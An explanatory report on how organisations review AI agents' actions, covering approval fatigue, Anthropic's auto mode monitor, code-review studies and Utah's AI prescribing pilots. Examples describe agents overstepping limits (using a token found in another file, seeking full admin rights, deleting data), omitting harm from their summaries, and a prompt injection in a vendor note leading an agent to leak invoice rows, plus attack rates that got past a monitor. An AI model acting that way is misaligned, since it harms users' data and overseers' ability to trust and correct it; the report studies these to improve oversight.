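An agent can do harm with an action it is allowed to take. An agent that uses Railway's connection service can use a permitted tool on the wrong project if the user has granted access to that project, although Abdelwahab claims that the service's fixed set of tools means an agent can't "go rogue". The billing agent could void 900 valid invoices with a token that only lets it void invoices. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. If its job includes managing updates, each step may be within its permissions.

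Some actions can't be reversed. A company can restore a deleted customer list from a backup, but if an agent emails the list to the wrong person, a backup can't undo the disclosure. It also can't undo a payment that a customer missed because of a wrong charge, or a public announcement that investors have acted on. For such actions, a delay before they take effect is more useful than a backup, because someone can still cancel them.

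Data can also leave the company when everything works as intended. Anthropic points out that a sandbox doesn't change what the agent sends to its model, so the model's provider still receives the files the agent reads. One healthcare team told Pan and colleagues that it relies on contracts that forbid the provider from training on the team's data. If the provider breaks such a contract, the team has a legal claim but can't get the data back.

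## Does human review catch dangerous actions?

Most of the harm that technical limits don't prevent comes from permitted actions taken in the wrong circumstances, such as voiding 900 valid invoices. To prevent this, companies usually have a person approve the action first. In an experiment with 1,053 testers, those who reviewed commands one after another approved about six in seven of the dangerous ones. Reviewers do better when they get few requests, can see what each would change, and have the time and skill to judge it, but they still miss many dangerous actions.

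### What a person can add

A reviewer may know things that the agent has never read. An engineer who remembers that 900 customers pay for two subscriptions can reject the billing agent's script even though it ran perfectly in staging. If a colleague told the agent to "clean up the old invoices", she can ask him whether he wanted them archived or deleted. An agent could ask him too, but only if it noticed the ambiguity, and the agents in Wang and colleagues' tests often overlooked hazards. A reviewer can also stop an action before it takes effect, which matters most when no backup could undo it.

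Some experiments support this case. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes a test on websites that used tricks such as hidden terms and unfavourable default settings. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the tricks when they supervised an agent. They often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. But eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so fast.

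In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet, went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

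The 59.6% block rate probably understates the participants' judgement. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants allowed and many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, they blocked 68%. On the other hand, more than a third of the agent's actions were out of bounds, so participants had far more reason to stay alert than someone supervising an agent that is nearly always right.

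### Five forms of review

"Human review" covers several arrangements that differ in what the person sees and when:

- **Approving each command:** the agent stops before an action and waits for a yes or no.
- **Approving a plan:** a person reads the intended steps once, before the agent starts work.
- **Reviewing code before release:** a person reads a finished change before it reaches production.
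- **Two-person sign-off:** someone other than the person who gave the agent its task must also agree.
- **Checking samples afterwards:** the agent acts first, and a person later examines some of what it did.

Checking a sample of actions afterwards can't prevent those actions, so it isn't human-in-the-loop review. Many people combine several forms of review. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, and 52.3% said they check the result once it has finished.

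### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison between people and auto mode, the automated action check in its coding agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one of the agent's requests showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

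Of the 1,053 commands, the testers refused 143 (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed six that they refused.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a command could run only when both the tester and auto mode allowed it, the two together would stop 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode would stop alone, and it requires a person to answer every request. The testers refused only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. Perhaps commands that the software classifies as harmless tend to look harmless to people too.

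Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have included more people who click quickly anyway, in which case fatigue explains only part of the fall. However, 33.6% of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

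### How far does the result carry over to real work?

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose. Someone who knows he is in a test environment might approve a deletion he would refuse at work, and paid participants may also hurry. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their own work, and the studies that did find bias among such experts found much weaker evidence of it. This research is about AI recommendations, not agents' commands, but it suggests that engineers working on their own systems would refuse more than 13.6%.

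Engineers would have to stop far more dangerous commands than the testers did to match auto mode's 89%. Even at four times the testers' rate, they would stop only 54%.

Anthropic also has some evidence from people working on their own projects. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent caused harm that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was as serious as deleting rows from a production database. The comparison is weak, because flagged sessions aren't typical. If users chose their own mode, those who approved by hand may also have been doing riskier work.

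The published results leave out how often the testers and auto mode stopped harmless commands. A check that blocked everything would score 100% and be useless. Auto mode clearly doesn't block everything, since one customer, Gusto, sees it block something in only about 10% of sessions. Anthropic's article also gives no examples of the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were. The company had a commercial reason to hope for this result, because it benefits when customers let its agent run for hours without interruption. Willison accepts that people who have to click "OK" every few steps will not keep a system safe, but he points out that auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

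The experiment tested only yes-or-no answers to single commands. Participants didn't review plans, finished code or a colleague's work, so it can't show that human review fails in general. Anthropic still advises customers to review an agent's actions themselves when they involve high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### What users approve in practice

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex. That may be right, but the approval rate alone isn't enough evidence. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests.

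The number of users who avoid permission requests altogether is better evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A company that relies on command approval should check whether its engineers have left it on.

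People who do get the requests often read them selectively. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, where respondents could choose several answers, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of a fast agent. Most respondents (76.6%) said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These answers are self-reported, and the testers' approval of clearly dangerous commands is a reason to doubt them.

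Users treat plans very differently, rejecting 39% of those that Anthropic's agent presents for approval. The agent presents a plan once, before the work begins, and writes it in ordinary language, so people seem to read it and form an opinion. But a user may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach, and Anthropic does not report how many dangerous plans users caught.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) describes a more direct test. People edited an agent's plan for everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or exchanging currency, and the agent then carried it out step by step. Involving users in the planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately, according to a later summary in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now a very old model, though the finding is about the users.

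Approving a plan is also of limited use because the agent may run into something the plan doesn't cover. At PocketOS, for example, a person who had approved a plan for the agent's original task could have stopped the deletion only if the agent had needed new approval to depart from that plan.

### Reviewers who believe the agent's account

Reviewers often rely on an agent's own account of its work, which makes automation bias more likely to do damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

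Approving an agent's work usually takes much less effort than checking it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 participants, using an agent that operates a web browser. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong result. Another task was to order a pizza. In one attempt, the participant read the agent's log and believed that three items had been added to the shopping cart, but the cart contained only two.

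The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants who used it found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The samples were very small and the tasks were harmless errands, but a billing engineer could easily make the same mistake, because searching for invoices with the same customer, amount and date also seems like a reasonable process.

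### Reviewing code that an agent wrote

A code reviewer has more information than someone who approves single commands, because she can read the whole change and run it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and in the other two passed the checks but contained a defect, such as a mistake in an unusual case. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

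Participants easily identified the visible failures, but resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five. A manager therefore learns little by asking reviewers how sure they are. The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, because success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

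A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but not for long. They caught 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are too small to be conclusive, but if the pattern is real, people reviewing an agent that is usually right will be inattentive when it is wrong.

Warning reviewers that an AI wrote the code may not help much either. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations while they reviewed four Python files (*Same Scrutiny, More Time*, 2026). People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants spent longer on the labelled passages, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex, but their eye movements showed no sign of a more thorough inspection.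 The researchers did not measure how many faults participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

Outside the laboratory, much of the code that agents write gets no recorded human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that agents had submitted to fairly popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and people took part in reviewing only 16%.

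In open-source projects with changes from both agents and people, humans took part in reviewing only 30% of the agents' changes, about the same as the 31% for human changes. However, about a quarter of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix something, compared with under 2% of comments on human changes. Some people may have read the code without leaving a record, and open-source projects are a poor guide to how a bank releases software.

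People may need more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds when the code was AI-generated. The reviewers may have been more careful with that code, or the code may have been worse.

### Second approvers and later checks

A second approver may notice what the first one missed. If each catches 40% of defects, roughly the rate in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, two independent reviewers would together catch 64%. In practice they wouldn't be fully independent, because both may rely on the same summary, and the second may relax knowing that a colleague has already looked. A second approver also guards against a dishonest colleague, which is the purpose of separation of duties.

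Amazon introduced a rule of this kind after the outage involving its coding agent Kiro. In a statement that TechTarget dates to 20 February 2026, Amazon listed "mandatory peer review for production access" among its new safeguards. The wording does not specify what the reviewer checks. A reviewer who sees each change could object to a command that deletes a live environment. But the rule may only require the reviewer to confirm that an engineer may enter production, in which case nobody else has to look at what the engineer's agent does there. Amazon gave no figures on how well the rule works.

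Research on ordinary software suggests that the reviewer should be a close colleague. *Streamlining change approval*, which draws on findings published in 2019, recommends peer review during development, supported by automated tests. DORA, the software delivery research programme behind it, found no evidence that more formal approval by people outside the team led to fewer failed changes. Such approval tends to make teams release changes in larger batches, which are riskier.

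The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had similar doubts about the boards that approve technology changes at financial firms. These boards approved over 90% of the major changes that the FCA reviewed from 2019, and some had not rejected a single one, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* adds that the FCA thought the boards might work more like flight control than an assurance function. Teams may prepare a change more carefully when they know a board will see it, which could explain a high approval rate here, as it could for Anthropic's 97%. But major changes were twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident, so there were problems for the boards to catch.

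Checking a sample of actions afterwards catches repeated mistakes well but often misses rare ones. Suppose a company reviews a random 5% of its agent's actions. If the agent makes the same mistake 60 times, there is a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one instance. If it deletes the customer database once, there is a 95% chance that the sample misses it. The company can also check whether approvers are doing their job by sampling approved requests and judging whether they should have gone through.

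### What makes a review effective

Of the forms of human review, approving every command has the strongest evidence against it. It stops very few dangerous actions in a long session, and it adds almost nothing to a good automated check. Competent code review is still worth having, although it misses many defects that tests also miss. A second approver is still useful against dishonesty, even if she overlooks some mistakes. Plan approval lets users steer an agent, but there is little evidence on whether it prevents harm.

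Reviewers are much more likely to catch a dangerous request when they can see its consequences. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this by having 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

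Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

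Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Even with the best display, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they were probably more alert than they would be at work, because half the requests were unsafe. With the short description, reviewers refused 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the share that Anthropic's testers refused. The two experiments differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones.

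Careful review takes so long that a company can do it for only a few requests. At 33 seconds each, 100 requests a day take 55 minutes, but judging code takes much longer. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went into fixing it. An engineer can spend ten minutes on each of five requests a day, but 100 requests would take her almost 17 hours.

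But fewer requests don't necessarily lead to better decisions. One group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. They could set each to "allow", "ask" or "never". They received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but approved 67% of the out-of-bounds requests they saw, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action by hand. Yan could not establish why. Participants finished the whole study in about 11 minutes, so fatigue can hardly have mattered much in either group.

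The rules might have helped if participants had used them to decide more in advance, but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent made its request. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked both of the agent's out-of-bounds attempts to read it without affecting the task, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. The participants who set rules reported feeling as much in control as the other groups, even though they blocked less. A company that wants its agents never to do something should therefore forbid it outright instead of relying on a reviewer to refuse each request.

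Expertise also matters. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners resolved 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The exact percentages are unreliable because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend is unsurprising. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Requests should therefore go to someone who knows the system rather than to whoever uses the agent most.

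The billing company could let its agent read logs and query the database without asking, and require a single approval before it deletes anything. The request would go to an engineer who knows the billing system. It would show how many invoices the script deletes and how many duplicates the import created. Software other than the agent should supply these numbers, because agents sometimes leave the harm out of their summaries. Such software can still miss violations, which would leave the reviewer without a warning. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built to track an agent's actions detected 89.2% of 120 violations.

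## When do organisations let agents act without prior approval?

Organisations usually drop prior approval for actions that have little effect, are easy to undo and are likely to be noticed if they go wrong. They do this because careful review is slow and most of what an agent does is harmless. Anthropic estimated in early 2026 that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its models were irreversible, or eight in 1,000. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reviewers with the best display took a median of 33 seconds per decision. At that rate, reviewing all 1,000 actions would take more than nine hours, while reviewing the eight irreversible ones would take less than five minutes. To save that time, an organisation needs a reliable way to identify the irreversible actions.

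Requiring approval also prevents agents from working when nobody is available to give it. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight and reviews their finished work in the morning. If every command needed approval, the agents would stop at the first one until morning.

### Anthropic's usage study

The 0.8% comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which covers millions of interactions from two sources. Records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contain whole sessions, but they come from a single product that people use mostly for programming. Records from Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build their own agents, cover thousands of customers, but Anthropic could examine only individual tool calls (requests to use a tool), not whole sessions.

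Claude Code's users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

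Most of the agent's turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was steady across model releases, so Anthropic thinks better models were only part of the reason. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

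The agent also stops by itself to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of these pauses, 12% were requests for missing credentials or access. The PocketOS agent should have asked too when its credentials didn't match, instead of using a token it found in another file. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not always stop at the right moments.

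Anthropic had a model classify 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls from its API. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Human involvement was less common in complex work (67%) than in very simple work (87%), probably in part because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps. The model sometimes labelled calls as involving a person when they didn't, so the true figures for human involvement are probably lower.

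### From approving to monitoring

Anthropic thinks experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. Beginners approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic advises governments not to require approval of every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The experiment with 1,053 testers supports the criticism of command-by-command approval, but it didn't test whether people who monitor an agent do any better.

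The interruptions are weak evidence that they do. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the five common reasons Anthropic lists, although some of the corrections may have done that. Beginners also have less need to interrupt, since they can refuse an action when the agent asks.

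People with 750 sessions may differ from beginners in ways other than experience. Someone whose agent deleted a week's work in the third session may have quit before reaching 750. Experienced users also tend to take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Most of them write software, which they can test before release. An agent's work in law or medicine is much harder to check, so people in those fields may be slower to stop approving each step.

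Usage data show what people allowed, but not what would have happened if they had allowed less. Anthropic did not count accidents in this study or compare outcomes between people who approved actions by hand and people who didn't. The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample, but it doesn't measure harm, because an email to a customer counts as much as the permanent loss of a database. Anthropic also couldn't tell production actions from tests, and some of the riskiest were probably security exercises.

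The data come from a single supplier, which benefits when customers give agents more freedom, and they end in early 2026. They are good evidence that experienced users prefer monitoring. The study doesn't measure how often monitoring fails to stop a serious mistake, which a company would need to know when deciding whether to let its own agent change production systems.

### What an automated action check does

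A company can let an agent act without prior human approval by using an automated check, often a second model, that allows harmless actions. If the check blocks an action, the agent can look for another way or ask the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which a separate agent decides whether to allow actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. Previously, users of OpenAI's coding agent had to choose between frequent approval requests and full access.

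Anthropic's version, auto mode, should block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session. Auto mode should never approve certain actions, such as sending secret keys to an outside server, even if the user asks for them. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself to go ahead.

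Anthropic gives three examples from its own staff's work of actions that auto mode blocked. After an upload to an internal drive failed, one agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Another tried to stop programs in about 2,000 places at once and had prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. A third, asked to set up read-only access to billing, chose a role with full administrative control. The examples resemble the accidents at PocketOS and, if the Financial Times is right, at AWS, because the agent had an ordinary task and its actions went far beyond it. But Anthropic chose the examples, so they don't show how often the check works.

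### Claude Code's new default

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve actions unless they changed the settings. Since 14 August, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen another setting. Auto mode remained optional at first for Enterprise customers and those who use Claude through a cloud provider, to give administrators time to review the change. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Enterprise administrators would get an email before their default changed.

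Many people never change a default, so a small company with no policy of its own may now have agents that act without asking for approval. Its administrator can still set a different mode for everyone or turn auto mode off.

Anthropic supports the change partly with its comparison of flagged sessions. Serious unrequested harm was less common in the flagged sessions that used auto mode (2.4%) than in those that used manual approval (6.3%). These sessions aren't a random sample, because Anthropic's software had flagged them as suspicious and they came only from customers who had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis.

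An invented example shows how such a sample can mislead. Suppose there are 100,000 sessions in each mode. The software flags 1,000 manual sessions, 63 of which contain serious harm, and 5,000 auto mode sessions, 120 of which contain serious harm. The rates among flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%, as Anthropic reports, yet auto mode has almost twice as many harmful sessions. With other numbers, auto mode's real advantage could be larger than it appears. To settle this, Anthropic would have to publish how many sessions it flagged in each mode and estimate how much harm went unflagged.

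Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode by adding artificial attacks to records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened auto mode's check against attacks that Apollo had shared, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened check caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Overall, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%.

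The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it was given. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses and made them more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted, so the 7% isn't a failure rate for ordinary work. But a company whose agent reads text from strangers should expect some attacks to get past the check, and it needs access limits and backups to contain the damage.

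Anthropic also reports that auto mode users at companies on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes. The most active programmers may have been the first to switch, so auto mode may not have caused all of the difference.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves. Some customers have a person review the agents' work at a later stage. At Adobe, agents build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries in auto mode, and engineers then review the finished changes. This seems a better use of the engineers' time than approving each command, because they can judge a finished page as a whole.

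### Letting software approve low-risk code

Some companies have also stopped requiring human review for some code changes. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes how the web hosting company Vercel did this for the code that runs its public website, sign-up process and customer dashboards. That code receives over 400 proposed changes a week, and until recently a person had to approve every one. An agent now approves 58% of them, and the average time to merge a change into the main code has fallen from 29 hours to 10.9.

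Vercel introduced the system in three steps. First, the agent labelled each change by risk without affecting how anyone worked, while the team compared the labels with its own judgement. The labels became accurate enough after about three weeks of adjustments. Engineers then saw the labels, with reasons, and could mark them as wrong. After that, the agent began approving low-risk changes. Phamous and colleagues explain that high-risk changes still need human review, and engineers can request it for any change.

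The agent's label now determines whether a person has to look at a change. This partly conflicts with the advice of the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Vercel's staff set the accuracy standard and tested the labels against it, but if the agent labels a dangerous change as low-risk, the change may go live without anyone reading it. Vercel could have people check a random sample of the changes the agent approved for such errors.

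*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) puts more weight on past results in its rules for runbooks, which are standard procedures that produce many similar changes. To qualify for automatic release, a runbook must have had no production incidents, few reversals and few rejections by human reviewers over the previous 60 days. It must also have produced enough changes to make that record meaningful. Each runbook has its own limit on the risk score of a change. Meta permanently bars some runbooks that have caused incidents or that affect sensitive areas. It also excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, so that nobody automates changes to its tests without human oversight. This precaution is sensible because a weakened test could let faulty code through later.

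Intercom, a customer service software company, reports in *AI is approving our pull requests* that AI approves over 19% of the code changes in its two main codebases with no human reviewer. An approved change reaches production in 12 minutes on average. Intercom argues that small, frequent changes are safer because engineers can find a fault quickly and restore the previous version while they still remember what they changed.

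Being able to undo a change quickly is a good reason to let an agent act without prior approval when a mistake would break a page, but a weaker one when the code moves money or deletes data. If a faulty change to the billing program charges customers twice, the engineers can restore the old program within minutes, but the customers have already paid.

Companies also need to decide who can change these rules. At the software company Ona, according to Stark, the head of product design and engineering must explicitly approve any change to the approval criteria or the reviewing agent's instructions. Ona treats switching to another AI model as a material change of policy. This is wise, because in Wang and colleagues' tests the same written rule worked almost perfectly with one model and failed with others.

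### Utah's prescribing pilots

One of the most detailed public plans for widening an AI system's autonomy covers a one-year pilot in Utah, which Nolla Health began in October 2026. In the pilot, AI diagnoses mild acne and prescribes creams and other skin treatments. The state suspended some of its rules to allow this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the type of review at each stage, and ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's patient numbers and minimum periods.

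| Stage | Patients | Physicians' role | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews at least 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | None given |

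(ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in stage 2 and weekly samples in stage 3. The table follows the state and the company.)

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets Nolla's system move to the next stage only if the system agrees with physicians at least 95% of the time and causes no serious harm, and the state approves in writing. If the system misses a target, it stays at its current stage, however much time has passed. After a serious incident, Nolla must tell the state within 24 hours and go back to having physicians approve everything. The agreement also forbids Nolla to disclaim legal liability for physical or medical harm in its terms of service.

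Rare harm could go undetected with so few patients. If none of the first 100 has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. The 95% target may also be easy to reach, since Nolla reports that clinicians already agree with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. Physicians who see the AI's answer first may rely on it too much, so their agreement doesn't prove that a prescription is right.

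Most of the pilot's safety probably comes from limits on what the AI may do. It can only choose from treatments approved in advance, and it can't prescribe pills or treat children, pregnant patients or severe acne. As a general rule, the state becomes less willing to test a use as the possible harm gets worse and harder to undo. An agent that can write any software script has no such fixed list of options. A billing agent limited to a few functions that its company has built would be a closer equivalent.

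An earlier pilot in Utah showed that people can disagree about what counts as low-risk. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions, which the state describes as routine work. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board asked for the pilot to be suspended. They argued that every refill requires a new assessment of the dose, side effects and possible drug interactions (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The Utah Department of Commerce rejected the request in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), mainly because a physician was still approving every refill.

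After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Slides from the State of Utah report that the AI tended to be overcautious and that clinicians agreed with it as often as with each other.

The state later tightened the conditions for reducing review. At first, Doctronic could qualify for the second stage after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines needs its own 250, and the state has removed two drugs from the list. Under the old rule, hundreds of simple renewals of other medicines could have qualified Doctronic for reduced review on a medicine it had hardly ever handled.

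### Criteria for waiving approval

These companies and the state of Utah work in very different fields, but their rules draw on much the same four criteria, though not every set of rules states all of them:

- **Reversibility:** whether someone can fully undo the action, including its effects on customers.
- **Blast radius:** how much damage one mistake can do.
- **Track record:** how often this system has performed this kind of action correctly while people were checking.
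- **Ease of detection:** how likely it is that someone will notice a mistake while it can still be corrected.

An action can do well on one criterion and badly on another. A wrong email to one customer has a small blast radius but can't be taken back. A wrong tax rate on every invoice is easy to correct in the program, but it may go unnoticed for months. A company should therefore judge an action by the criterion on which it does worst, rather than average the four. The table applies this rule to the invented billing company.

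| Agent's action | Reversibility | Blast radius | Detection | Reasonable rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the billing job's logs | Changes nothing, but a leak is permanent | One job's logs | Poor without access records | No approval, if the agent can't send data out |
| Void up to 20 duplicate invoices | Good | 20 invoices | Good, if staff compare invoices with subscriptions every morning | No approval after a clean trial period, then samples |
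| Delete invoices | Only from a backup | Possibly every invoice | Uncertain | Approval every time |
| Restart the job for all customers | Poor, because refunds don't undo overdrafts | 48,000 customers | Fast, but after the charges | Approval every time |

A good track record doesn't make up for an action being hard to undo. An agent that has restarted a billing job correctly 300 times could still have a failure rate of 1%, and one failure could charge tens of thousands of people twice. A track record is more useful for voiding invoices, where a mistake does little harm and each correct action adds evidence.

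The criteria also leave out the harm of waiting. When attackers are already exploiting a vulnerability, that harm can justify letting an agent install a tested fix without approval.

Judging actions one at a time can also miss harm that builds up. An agent that may void 20 invoices at a time without approval could void 2,000 by repeating the action 100 times, so the company needs a daily limit as well. It also has to decide in advance when to require human approval again. It should do so after a serious mistake, and also when the agent gets a new model or a wider access token or the data changes, until the agent has built a new track record.
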